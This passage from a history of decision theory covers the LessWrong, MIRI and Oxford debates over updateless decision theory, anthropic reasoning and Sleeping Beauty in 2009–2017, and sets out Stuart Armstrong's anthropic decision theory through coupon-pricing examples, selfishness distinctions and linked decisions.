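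You can use UDT to decide whether to buy the ticket, given how much you care about each copy, without deciding which of these answers is correct. This was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for not adopting it outright. He accepted that it handled anthropic problems that his own theory did not, but thought it could not be used to decide what to believe.

Vladimir Slepnev, another regular contributor, complained that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning but that it mostly avoided the subject. Dai said he had been open about that and referred to his remark about ethics. Slepnev could not accept that the answers were a matter of taste. Someone who goes through many experiments that split her into copies will remember how often each result came up, and Slepnev thought there must be a fact about what frequencies she should expect. Nobody could say what determined those frequencies, and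 he asked whether it might be the thickness of the silicon in the computers running the copies, or the programs themselves.

Dai gave an example in which remembered frequencies are a poor guide. In each round, an experimenter copies a person called A twice, producing B and C. All three guess whether they are A and then learn the truth. The experimenter then copies all three and gives a piece of cake to each new copy whose original guessed correctly. Finally, he deletes everyone except the original A and starts again. The survivor remembers having been A every time, yet always guessing "not A" produces two pieces of cake per round, while always guessing "A" produces one.

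Slepnev called this cheating, because it changes the frequencies by killing the witnesses. If an experimenter kills people whose coins land heads, the survivors will remember only tails, but nobody thinks they should have expected tails. One-third of all those who learn a label in Dai's example find that they are A, but Slepnev was not sure that this was the right way to count either. He also observed that if quantum theory is right about branching, an ordinary coin toss splits the observer too, and people still see heads about half the time. Slepnev wanted to know why some expectations about coins are better than others. Dai's example does not explain this, although it does show that one kind of frequency should not guide bets.

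In a later exchange, Dai quoted his old remark from the everything-list that without a decision theory one might as well believe anything, and asked Katja Grace why she stayed out of the discussions of UDT. Grace raised a more basic doubt, asking whether he meant that beliefs must lead to reasonable decisions or only to some decision. Dai said one could start with the second requirement, but should keep looking if a theory of anthropic belief produced only unreasonable decisions.

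Grace saw no reason to trust her sense of which decisions were reasonable more than her grasp of probability and logic. If anything, she trusted it less, because people are more strongly motivated to justify certain actions than to hold particular views about abstract probability. She also argued that beliefs would be constrained even without considering decisions, because Bayes's rule limits what one may believe. Dai asked what justified Bayes's rule. He argued that it is appropriate only under certain conditions, that uncertainty about one's location violates them, and that this is hard to see except by studying decisions. Grace answered that his examples showed only that Bayes's rule gives unwelcome results when combined with a poor decision theory, which might be the fault of the decision theory.

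The driver problem and Psy-Kosh's problem each give some support to both Grace and Dai. In both problems, a credence that is correct for bets paid separately leads to a bad choice when several decisions share one payoff. Changing how the agent uses the credence can fix this, as Grace's answer suggests. But finding out what the credence was good for required an analysis of payoffs, which is closer to Dai's view. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a much later LessWrong essay, takes a position like Grace's. It holds that SIA has its own justification. It accepts that someone might reject SIA for making no sense as a rule of belief, but regards a poor fit with evidential decision theory as a different kind of complaint.

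A commenter in the thread with Grace argued that any change in how an agent assigns probabilities can be offset by a change in how it decides, so that it behaves the same way. He concluded that the agent's probabilities and decision rule should be judged together, by the behaviour they produce. Another commenter had once agreed with Dai's 2001 remark but was giving up that view, because causal, evidential and timeless decision theorists all say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads.

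## Fellowships, visits and workshops, 2009–2015

Most of the 2009 argument took place in public, in LessWrong posts and comments. Several participants also met in person, first at a house the Singularity Institute ran for visitors and later at research workshops, and some shared a private mailing list. A few Oxford researchers also took part, mostly when the subject was not UDT.

### The visiting fellows

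In the summer of 2009, while Dai and Yudkowsky were explaining their theories online, the institute put up fifteen LessWrong readers in a house in Santa Clara, California. One of them, a software developer from Sweden, stayed for five weeks, worked on papers with the institute's Carl Shulman, and remembered discussing "weird forms of decision theories and counter-factual everything".

That December Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, turned the gathering into a rolling programme with a LessWrong post, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. Fellows got room and board, and airfare if they needed it, but no stipend. Her sample of current projects began with decision theory, anthropic inference and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", and also included editing a forecasting website and improving the LessWrong wiki. The institute worried that generally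 useful results in AI might help someone build an unsafe system, and she evidently thought decision theory and anthropic inference carried little of that risk.

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, interviewed people at the institute in February 2011. They told him that the fellows were working on what would make an AI friendly and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, later checked Karnofsky's notes and added that the fellows had also been "formalizing and Revising Updateless Decision Theory". This is good evidence that fellows worked on Dai's theory, but Murray did not say which ones or what they achieved. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, and the institute spent around $500,000 a year. The programme was due to end that March, with a "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow in June.

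Karnofsky was unimpressed by the institute's research record because its publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance, and because the people best placed to judge its arguments seemed to be ignoring them. The institute answered that it was trying to publish in academic journals. In a November 2011 LessWrong discussion about the institute's reputation for lacking rigour, one reader made the harsher claim that essentially no academics believed it did high-quality research.

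Working with Oxford was one way to answer such critics. The same discussion mentions a joint paper by Shulman and Bostrom about whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that AI is feasible. This question involves the same selection effect as Bostrom's example of life on Earth. The paper is a clear case of the two institutes collaborating on anthropic reasoning, but it addresses what to believe about AI rather than how an agent should choose.

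### An early workshop and a private mailing list

*AI Risk and Opportunity*, a history that the institute published in 2012, reports that its discussions of decision theory led first to a workshop and then to a mailing list. Members were using the list by April 2010, so if the history has the order right, the workshop took place before then. The institute's published list of research workshops starts in November 2012, and no date, place or list of participants for the earlier meeting has surfaced, so the public record doesn't show whether anyone from Oxford attended. The history also claimed that the mailing list soon hosted some of the world's most advanced work in decision theory, and one reader begged the institute to stop making that claim.

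More is known about the mailing list, because members sometimes took its problems to LessWrong. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, sent it a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor:

1. The predictor cannot run the agent's whole program, so it tries to prove what the program will do.
2. The agent can run the predictor's program. It does so, and finds out whether the opaque box contains the million.
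3. Because the agent got this answer by direct simulation, it treats the contents of the box as fixed whatever it chooses. It therefore takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000.

An agent too weak to simulate the predictor could have taken one box and won the million. Drescher credited Dai and others with Prisoner's Dilemma cases that had the same flaw, including one in which an agent with a faster computer leads both players to betray each other.

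Slepnev published the problem on LessWrong in May 2011, thirteen months after Drescher sent it to the list. In *Example decision theory problem*, he asked whether LessWrong could help with such questions or the list's members should "keep working as a small clique". One reader answered that the clique was barely active and could go a month between emails. Slepnev also mentioned that Dai had a tentative theory that solved the problem. This was probably UDT2, which Dai sent to the list in 2011. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Slepnev first made the idea behind UDT2 public in a September 2013 post, and Dai described it himself the following January.

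Some of the discussion of Armstrong's work also took place on this list. In *Anthropic decision theory* (ADT), Armstrong (2011) proposed settling self-locating problems through linked decisions and preferences, without self-locating probabilities. In May 2014 Nesov recalled that the list had "hosted discussions on UDT and ADT" but was now dormant. He was commenting on *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*, a post by someone who hoped to bring together people from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, and had never heard of the earlier list. Nesov did not say who had taken part in the ADT discussions, or whether Armstrong was among them, but his remark means that the public posts and papers do not record the whole exchange.

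### Visits to Oxford

In 2012 Dai asked on LessWrong why people there discussed AI strategy so much less than decision theory. A member of the Singularity Institute replied that almost none of its strategy work had been published, but there had been "thousands upon thousands of hours of dialogue" involving its own researchers, those at the Future of Humanity Institute, and a few others. Shulman, for example, had just spent two weeks in Oxford working with people there almost every day.

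The figure comes from the institute, and there is no published log to check it against. Even if it is accurate, the hours went to strategy questions, such as whether humanity should hurry to copy human brains in software before anyone builds AI by other means. Sleeping Beauty and UDT may have come up, but nobody claimed they did. The institute expected much of the strategy work to appear in the book Bostrom was writing on superintelligence.

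A draft of Bostrom's book was circulating among MIRI's visitors by October 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's representatives said that some workshop participants were joining a reading group on the book. They also said that MIRI could concentrate on technical work because other organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, now did strategic research. This division of labour may help explain who attended MIRI's workshops.

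### MIRI's workshops, 2012–2014

The first workshop on MIRI's list took place in November 2012, shortly before the Singularity Institute took its new name. It had only four participants, whom the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) names as Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász. Six more week-long or longer workshops followed in the next eighteen months. MIRI's *Research Workshops* names the participants in each and, for most of them, summarises the work:

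| Workshop | Main subjects | Participants from Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | Self-trust, definability of truth | None |
| April 2013, Berkeley | Self-trust, cooperation between programs | Armstrong, Daniel Dewey |
| July 2013, Berkeley | Self-trust, probabilities for mathematical statements | None |
| September 2013, Berkeley | Decision theory, including UDT | None |
| November 2013, Oxford | Reflective agents, probabilistic logic, logical uncertainty | Armstrong, Dewey, Jacob Hilton |
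| December 2013, Berkeley | Self-trust, probabilistic logic | None |
| May 2014, Berkeley | Decision theory, self-trust | None |

"Self-trust" here means what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a machine will rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version will act well. If the new version acts on proofs from the same axioms, the old version must prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem rules this out, because it implies that a consistent formal system able to do arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The obstacle is a precise version of a question the institute had described to Karnofsky as one of its main ones, which was how to build something that keeps the same goal as it repeatedly changes its own code.

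Armstrong and Dewey, who both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, attended the three-week workshop in April 2013. The participants improved a result from November about how a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and continued work on self-trust. They also wrote a paper about programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Löb's theorem implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof they need and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The program does not cooperate with an opponent that always defects, because it cannot prove that the opponent will cooperate.

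This was the closest a workshop with Oxford participants came to LessWrong's decision theory. It addresses a problem Yudkowsky had struggled with when a reader entered a CDT program in a pool of TDT programs. It doesn't bear on Sleeping Beauty, because neither player is unsure who or where it is.

Armstrong and Dewey attended again in November 2013, when MIRI held one of these workshops in Oxford for the first time. MIRI (2013) had announced in August that the subjects would be reflective agents, probabilistic logic and how to assign prior probabilities to logical statements, and its later summary lists the same subjects. The third mattered for UDT because Dai had not supplied the theory of logical uncertainty it needed. But a solution would have been useful for any agent that is uncertain about mathematics, including one that never has to reason about its own location.

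The September 2013 workshop was about UDT. Its eleven participants included Dai, Drescher, Slepnev and Yudkowsky, who had been arguing about the subject online for four years. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran also attended. According to Timelines Wiki, he had blogged in 2007 about a decision procedure that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The participants looked for well-posed problems, extended the work on cooperating programs, and, by MIRI's account, "made some progress on formalizing updateless decision theory". Dai's attendance surprised one LessWrong reader, because Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory. He thought it helped people who might build unsafe AI as much as it helped anyone else. Dai replied that he was human, had conflicting motivations, and was curious where the others would take the theory.

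Nobody from Oxford is on the list for that week or for the May 2014 workshop, where MIRI (2014) planned to work on decision theory and on "tiling agents", its name for agents that build successors like themselves. All nine participants in May had been to earlier workshops. Armstrong and Dewey had too, but they were not among the nine.

Judging by these lists, the Oxford work on anthropics and the LessWrong work on UDT probably did not come together at a MIRI workshop. The documented exchange took place mainly in forum posts and papers, with some private conversation, such as Bostrom's talk with Yudkowsky about shared responsibility, and an unknown amount on the mailing list. The subject may still have come up in person at workshops. Armstrong spent up to three weeks at one with Yudkowsky in April 2013, a year and a half after posting a paper on the problem they had both written about, and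 MIRI's summaries mostly mention results that somebody meant to write up. The lists are better evidence of what the two groups chose to work on together, which for most of that time was mathematical logic.

### Cambridge and Berkeley, 2015

Armstrong presented his theory to academic decision theorists in May 2015 at the *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence Conference*, held by Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy. The conference covered agents whose confidence about what they will decide affects how they deliberate, such as the absent-minded driver.

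The speakers included Easwaran, Slepnev, Alan Hájek, Joseph Halpern, James Joyce (a leading defender of CDT) and Wlodek Rabinowicz (who had written on the absent-minded driver problem). Armstrong gave the last talk on Saturday 16 May, "Anthropic decision theory". Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI had spoken earlier that day. Only one other talk had a title close to his subject, Preston Greene's "Causal Unratifiability and the Simulation Argument".

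MIRI helped organise the conference. Logic List's *Self Prediction in Decision Theory and AI* (2015) reports that MIRI also funded it, with extra money for students from two philosophical charities. Afterwards MIRI listed six talks that dealt with its own research agenda: three by its staff, one by Slepnev, one by Armstrong, and a public lecture by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It described Armstrong, who also had his job in Oxford, as a "MIRI research associate", though it is unclear when he received that title. His place on the programme shows that professional decision theorists had a chance to hear about ADT. It is weaker evidence that they had sought it out, since he was affiliated with MIRI, one of the organisers.

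MIRI also held three short introductory workshops in Berkeley that year on "logical decision theory", its name for the family of theories that includes TDT and UDT. No one from Oxford attended the first, in early May. Manav Bhushan of Oxford and Greene attended the second, in June. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher then at Oxford, came to the third, from 28 to 30 August. Soares was also there, and in 2017 he and Levinstein published a paper on decision theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

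## Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, 2011–2017

The theory that Armstrong presented in Cambridge in 2015 began with a search he described on LessWrong early in 2011. He had spent three weeks looking for a new theory of anthropics that could handle copying, deleting and merging people, as well as decisions that several copies make alike. He ended up back at Dai's updateless decision theory, which he now thought had contained such a theory all along.

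Armstrong had also had to give up a position of his own, after finding a flaw in the proof of SIA he had offered in an earlier post. Roughly, he had not considered cases like Psy-Kosh's, in which people who have no decision to make still care how things turn out. His new rule did not use self-locating probabilities. Under it, an agent judges an act by supposing that the agent and everyone who will decide the same way perform it. The agent works out how good the result would be in each possible world, including those in which the agent doesn't exist, and averages over the worlds using their ordinary probabilities.

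Dai's procedure already did all of this. Armstrong added that the answer depends on how much the copies care about one another, which descriptions of these puzzles often leave out. He illustrated this with the charity game, in which a coin makes either one or nine of ten people "deciders" and the group does best to plan on "nay". If only the deciders care about the donation, however, the group should agree on "yea". Each person has a 9/10 chance of being a decider on tails and a 1/10 chance on heads, so a plan of "yea" is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 = $455 to her, while "nay" is worth $350. The $910 average that gave altruists the wrong answer is the right figure for these people, because it leaves out only occasions they don't care about.

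Armstrong posted a full paper as a preprint in October 2011. *Anthropic decision theory I* (Armstrong 2011) began a series of six LessWrong posts on 1 November that went through the paper's arguments. Armstrong thanked Bostrom, Sandberg, Shulman, Grace, Salamon, Dai and Yudkowsky, among others, so he evidently had help from both communities. Dai replied by asking him to cite Dai's everything-list message of February 2001, which had proposed choosing as if all instances of oneself would make the same choice. The final version of the paper does not list that message in its references.

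The Future of Humanity Institute published that version as a technical report, which Oxford's record of Armstrong's work dates to 1 September 2017. In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, the LessWrong post announcing the report, Armstrong described anthropic decision theory (ADT) as "basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems". He claimed one advantage over UDT, that he could justify the same approach in this narrower area from fewer and more natural assumptions.

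### Why he stopped looking for the probability

Armstrong thought that the usual ways of determining a probability all fail once copies are involved. One can count frequencies per waking or per experiment, and nothing about the coin favours either. Calibration depends on the same choice. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To be perfectly calibrated, Beauty would have to always give tails a probability of 2/3 if each waking counts as one forecast, or 1/2 if each experiment does.

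Dutch book arguments look more promising. They are meant to show that someone with the wrong probabilities will accept bets that lose her money whatever happens. A halfer, for example, might be offered even-money bets at two stages. On Sunday she wins £15 if the coin lands tails and loses £15 if it lands heads. At every waking she wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. If she considers each bet separately, she has no objection to any of them. But if the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10, and if it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she ends up £5 poorer either way.

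However, a halfer can avoid this by remembering that her other self will accept whatever she accepts. The waking bet is then worth 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £20 = −£5 to her, so she turns it down while still believing that heads and tails are equally likely. A halfer who ignores her other self does lose money on the bets, but it is not clear whether her mistake is being a halfer or ignoring her other self.

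Armstrong told a reader of the 2011 series that a decision depends on what an agent wants, the probabilities she assigns, and how far she thinks her choice settles what her copies do. With enough observation and some assumptions, one can separate her wants from the other two, but when there are copies, one generally can't separate her probabilities from what she thinks her choice settles. The reader objected that even in ordinary life, nobody can infer a person's probabilities from behaviour without knowing or assuming something about what the person wants. That is true, but Armstrong's problem remains even when we know exactly what the agent wants.

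Armstrong said he had also been a great believer in Neal's method of conditioning on everything one remembers, until he noticed that it is inconsistent over time. Suppose you are either the only person of your kind or one of a million identical copies, and each person is about to toss a coin twenty times. Before the tosses, somebody with your memories certainly exists in both cases, so Neal's method doesn't favour the million. Afterwards, you remember a particular sequence. A lone person had only about one chance in a million of getting that sequence, while the chance that at least one of a million copies got it is about 60%. You will therefore become almost certain that there are a million of you, whatever sequence you get, and you can predict this before tossing the coin. The reader who had been defending Neal's method gave it up.

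### Three principles

ADT replaces the search for a probability with three principles about decisions, from which Armstrong derives what each kind of Beauty should do.

The first, anthropic diachronic consistency, applies when an agent and her future copies all want the same things. If the earlier agent would bind the copies to a decision, given the chance, then they should make that decision even though nobody has bound them. For example, Beauty can work out on Sunday how she wants her later selves to bet, and she should bet that way when she wakes.

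This idea also supports paying Omega in counterfactual mugging, so people who refuse to pay may distrust it. It is easier to accept in Beauty's case, because Omega's victim has seen the coin land tails and knows that paying will gain her nothing, whereas Beauty learns nothing on waking that rules out heads or tails. It is harder to see how she could justify breaking the plan she made on Sunday.

Some versions of the problem have no Sunday self. In Bostrom's Incubator, a machine creates one or two people from nothing, so there was no earlier person who might have bound them. Under Armstrong's second principle, irrelevant outside details, a difference outside the agents' situation should not change their decision if it leaves their options, the outcomes, the probabilities and their preferences the same. He imagines offering to tell a newly woken Beauty whether there had been an earlier version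 of her who thought about binding her. She should not pay for the answer, because it would not help her decide. So the people in the Incubator should bet as they would if someone had gone to sleep on Sunday and been copied.

Selfish copies need a third principle, because they want different things and so the first principle does not apply to them. Under the principle of irrelevant inside details, agents should make the same decision in two situations if they know that both have the same setup, the same possible combinations of decisions and the same payoffs to each agent under each combination. Identical copies always decide alike, so the possible combinations exclude any in which one accepts an offer and the other refuses.

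A causal decision theorist can object that a rule that considers only matching choices seems to assume that evidential decision theory is right. She thinks each copy should hold the other's choice fixed, so she also cares about the combinations in which their choices differ. Armstrong admits the difficulty but answers that even causal decision theorists would want other people, and their own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents could regard it as a deal that benefits them all. This is the weakest of the three arguments. An agent may want everyone to keep to a deal without it being rational for her to keep to it herself, and the two sides in Newcomb's problem have been arguing about that question since 1969. But only the results for selfish agents depend on the principle, not those for altruists.

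### What a coupon is worth

Armstrong turns Sleeping Beauty into a decision problem. Each time she wakes, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He makes the seller a machine because a thorough altruist would otherwise have to consider the seller's losses. The most Beauty should pay for the coupon depends on what she cares about.

Suppose first that all the money goes to a cause she supports. On Sunday she reasons that if the coin lands heads, she will buy one coupon at price *x* and lose *x*, and if it lands tails, she will buy two and make 1 − *x* on each. The expected gain to the cause is

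½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive as long as *x* is below 2/3. By the first principle she should pay anything up to about 67p when she wakes. This is the price one would expect from a thirder, but Beauty has at no point given tails a probability of 2/3. She used 1/2 and counted the two purchases.

A total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of everyone affected, makes the same calculation and pays the same price. *Anthropic Decision Theory III* describes a Beauty who would rather have a chocolate bar herself than let Snow White have it, but who doesn't mind which of her copies gets it. Her indifference between copies is enough for her to pay 2/3 as well.

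The same coupon illustrates the subtitle of *Anthropics: why probability isn't enough* (2012), another technical report Armstrong wrote for the institute. In it he argued that people had concentrated on self-locating probabilities and neglected other things that affect decisions, such as whether copies think of themselves as acting together. Two Beauties might both support the cause but reason differently about the coin. One uses SIA, so she gives tails a probability of 2/3, but she takes credit for only half of the joint profit on tails because her other self is responsible for the rest. The coupon is worth 2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* to her, so she stops buying at 2/3. The other uses SSA, so she gives tails a probability of 1/2, but she takes credit for the whole profit. She does the same calculation that Beauty did on Sunday and also stops at 2/3, so the two make the same purchases despite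 disagreeing about the probability of tails.

One reader pointed out that this equivalence holds only if the reference class used for SSA is exactly the set of people responsible for the decision. Another reader argued that in Psy-Kosh's problem, where the class might include people who are not asked to decide, SIA with divided responsibility gives the right answer and SSA with total responsibility doesn't. Armstrong accepted the restriction. He said the 2012 report was only meant to show that probabilities alone are not enough, and that the real results were in the ADT paper.

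An average utilitarian judges an outcome by how well off people are on average. Suppose she regards the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as two people and cares about nobody else. On tails each of them makes 1 − *x*, so the average gain is 1 − *x* and the second purchase adds nothing to it. The expected value of buying is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so she should pay no more than 50p, as a halfer would.

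Now suppose that she also cares about eight bystanders who have no part in the experiment. If the coin lands tails, ten people share the gain, and if it lands heads, nine people share the loss. She breaks even when

2(1 − *x*)/10 = *x*/9,

so *x* = 9/14, or about 64p. Nothing about the coin or the wakings has changed. With more bystanders the price keeps rising towards that of the total utilitarian:

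| Other people she cares about | Highest price for the coupon |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 = £0.50 |
| 1 | 4/7 ≈ £0.57 |
| 8 | 9/14 ≈ £0.64 |
| 98 | 99/149 ≈ £0.66 |
| No limit | approaches 2/3 ≈ £0.67 |

SSA has a well-known difficulty with this pattern. The eight bystanders can be placed in Beauty's reference class instead of among the people she cares about. If the coin landed heads, one of nine people is then a Beauty, and if it landed tails, two of ten are. When she finds that she is a Beauty, the odds on tails become 1/5 to 1/9, and her probability of tails is again 9/14. Each price in the table equals the probability SSA would give with the same number of outsiders in the reference class.

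Armstrong regards the two problems as closely analogous. It seems wrong for a belief about a coin to depend on who belongs in the reference class. In ADT, the boundary determines whose welfare the agent averages, and it is less strange for her decisions to depend on whom she cares about. It is still odd that eight uninvolved strangers should raise the price of a coupon by 14p, but that is a familiar sort of complaint about average utilitarianism, and a total utilitarian need not worry about it.

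### Two kinds of selfishness

Selfishness proved harder to define than altruism. Even a selfish person normally cares about her own future, or she would have no reason to plan, so Armstrong has to say which people count as her. He calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and they differ only in name. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, and it is equally likely to be either.

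A *physically* selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty. If Snow White exists in her place, what happens to Snow White is no concern of hers. A *psychologically* selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White when they both exist, but if only one of them exists, she cares about that one, because it has the same mind as she does. If everyone pays *x* for the coupon, the results from Sleeping Beauty's point of view are:

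| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The psychologically selfish column is identical to the average utilitarian's, so the third principle requires the same decision. The physically selfish agent expects to gain ½ − ¾*x*, exactly half of what the total utilitarian expects, and halving every value doesn't change the best choice. (As worded, the principle requires equal payoffs in each outcome, but here the two columns match only after averaging the two heads worlds. Armstrong seems to mean expected payoffs.) The factor of two does matter for an agent with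 mixed motives. An agent who gives equal weight to psychological selfishness and total utilitarianism will pay up to 60p, while one who gives equal weight to the two kinds of selfishness will pay only about 57p.

In his 2011 series, Armstrong treated selfish agents as betting like halfers, with some complications, and Dai objected. In the Incubator, heads puts one person in Room 1, and tails puts one person in each of Rooms 1 and 2. Dai read Armstrong's method as implying that a selfish person who doesn't know her room should pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails, and that after learning she is in Room 1 she should also pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. Both prices can't be right, because someone could then trade with her so that she was certain to lose money. If she would pay 50 cents for the heads ticket before learning her room, it should be worth more to her once she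 learns she is in Room 1, since it would be worthless in Room 2.

The later distinction between two kinds of selfishness partly resolves this. A psychologically selfish person values the heads ticket at 1/2 before she knows her room and at 2/3 after learning that it is Room 1. A physically selfish person values it at 1/3 before and 1/2 after. Each pair of values is consistent, but the two 50-cent prices that bothered Dai combine the psychologically selfish value before she knows her room with the physically selfish value afterwards. ADT does not determine which kind of selfishness an ordinary selfish person has.

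Dai wondered more broadly whether selfish preferences were legitimate at all or just a kind of insanity. After Armstrong's paper set him thinking about the subject, he wrote *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post asking how people come to care about themselves more than others when their brains cannot contain a description of them at birth. He proposed that this happens because human minds are not updateless. Armstrong returned to the problem in 2014 with the post "'Solving' selfishness for UDT", which he later placed at the end of his collected series on ADT.

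By 2017 Armstrong had concluded that selfishness is not a stable concept, because an agent who can change her own definition of it will have a reason to do so. He also thought philosophers were wrong to start with a theory of personal identity and derive from it what a selfish person should want. He would start with what an agent wants and derive a useful notion of identity from that. This is reasonable for a designer who can choose an agent's preferences, but a person about to be copied may still feel that there is a fact about which of the resulting people will be her, and that her preferences ought to follow it.

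### Agents who are not identical

The three principles apply only to copies that are exactly alike and know it. Real agents seldom meet these conditions, so Armstrong extends the theory by defining a *linking* between two agents' decisions as any restriction on which combinations of decisions they can reach, for example "we will both decide the same way" or "we will decide in opposite ways". A linking is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

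If two identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma both believe that they will act alike, each sees that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation and betraying leads to mutual betrayal. Both therefore cooperate, which makes the belief true, so this linking of their decisions is self-confirming. If they instead believe that they will act in opposite ways, each prefers to be the one who betrays, so both betray and the belief is false.

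An agent using ADT accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who will do the same. It then maximises expected utility, assuming the linking holds and using the ordinary probabilities of the various worlds. On LessWrong, Armstrong described this as a module in an agent's program. The module temporarily assumes that the agent's decision is linked with another agent's, calculates what each would do if both believed this, and accepts the assumption only if the decisions match and the other agent has such a module too. If two programs are identical except that one lacks the module, they are not linked. The program with the module might correctly predict that both would decide alike, but acting on that prediction could make it false.

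His example is a slight variation on the coupon problem. Both agents support the same cause, but the second dislikes trading, so buying a coupon is worth 5p less to her. Each pair in the table gives the expected value of buying for the first agent, then for the second.

| Price | If they assume no link | If they both assume they will decide alike | Does the assumption come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
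| £0.60 | −£0.10, −£0.15 | +£0.10, +£0.05 | Yes, both buy |
| £0.66 | −£0.16, −£0.21 | +£0.01, −£0.04 | No, only the first buys |
| £0.70 | −£0.20, −£0.25 | −£0.05, −£0.10 | Yes, both refuse |

At 60p the agents do better because they rightly assume that their decisions are linked. At 66p, assuming this would make it false. They then treat their decisions as independent and both refuse, so they decide alike, but only because neither assumed they would. The assumption fails at prices between about 63p and 67p and holds at all other prices.

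One reader quoted Yudkowsky's definition of timeless decision theory (TDT), asked what was new, and said the material seemed rather obvious. "Then I've succeeded in my presentation", Armstrong answered, saying that nobody had been making such points about anthropic behaviour until he started. A TDT agent takes its observations into account before choosing, while an agent using anthropic decision theory (ADT) does not adjust the probabilities of the worlds for the fact that it exists.

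Linkings also replace one function of the reference class, which SSA needs somebody to specify before it can give an answer. In ADT, the agents who decide with you are those whose decisions are linked with yours, so the definition determines who they are. The agent's preferences serve the other function, as the bystanders showed. ADT in effect divides the old reference class into the people who decide as you do and the people you care about, who need not be the same.

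Armstrong acknowledges a large gap in the extension. Two agents may have several self-confirming linkings available. Causal decision theory corresponds to one of them, "the other agent will maximise its utility as if we decided independently", which also comes true if both believe it. Often another linking is better for both agents. But if they prefer different linkings, they have to bargain over the gains, and ADT has no theory of bargaining. Armstrong says this part of his paper therefore does not tell anyone what they ought to do until someone supplies a fair, or at least agreed, way of dividing gains. He assumes there is one and moves on, because identical agents who follow the same strategy can't expect to gain at each other's expense.

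UDT has the same gap. Replying to the 2017 announcement, one of UDT's developers sorted its problems into four levels. The first was uncertainty about one's own location, which he would solve by rewriting each puzzle as a game with a single player who has imperfect information. He placed Armstrong's work at this level. The second was finding one's copies in the world, the third was logical uncertainty, and the fourth was dealing with other powerful agents, which he described as "pretty much warfare and chaos". He thought the first two were definitively solved. Armstrong liked the scheme but doubted that anything at the fourth level would be clean. In this scheme, ADT is a fairly complete theory of the easiest level, but its account of agents who differ soon raises problems at the hardest.

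### The Presumptuous Philosopher and Doomsday

Armstrong applied ADT to the two cases that had made SIA and SSA hard to accept. In his version of the Presumptuous Philosopher, the universe has either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and a philosopher using SIA will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong points out that these odds require more philosophers in the larger universe, not just more observers. If each universe had exactly one philosopher, a philosopher using SIA should regard the two as equally likely, because an observer in the larger one is a trillion trillion times less likely to be that philosopher. Armstrong therefore supposes that the smaller universe has one philosopher and the larger has a trillion trillion.

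Under ADT, they should accept the extreme odds if they are total utilitarians. They all make the same bet, so in the larger universe each win is repeated a trillion trillion times. Armstrong finds this no more counterintuitive than maximising expected utility when enormous gains have tiny probabilities, though many people find that practice very counterintuitive. He has moved the difficulty from physics to ethics, as Dai did with the same case in 2009, and the philosopher no longer claims to know which theory is true.

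Armstrong says that selfish philosophers avoid the paradox because each counts only his own winnings and so bets at even odds. This is correct for psychological selfishness but conflicts with the paper's account of physical selfishness, in which a philosopher attaches no value to worlds where he doesn't exist. If the universe is small, there is only one chance in a trillion trillion that he is the philosopher who exists there, so he gives almost no weight to a loss in that universe and will accept the same odds as the total utilitarian. The passage matches Armstrong's 2011 account of selfishness, and he may not have revised it when he added the second kind. His only reply in the paper is that the concept is unstable, which does not show that selfish philosophers avoid the paradox.

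A population that mixes altruistic and selfish philosophers is less of a problem. The two groups would decide differently even if they all believed that their decisions were linked, so the linking is not self-confirming, and an altruistic philosopher does not mistakenly count the selfish ones as betting with him.

ADT does not assign a probability to extinction, so Armstrong recasts the Doomsday argument as a decision. He imagines an event X, with probability *p*, that ensures humanity's survival. The total number of humans will be larger if X happens than if it doesn't. A second event, Y, has the same probability but is unrelated to X. An average utilitarian can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens.

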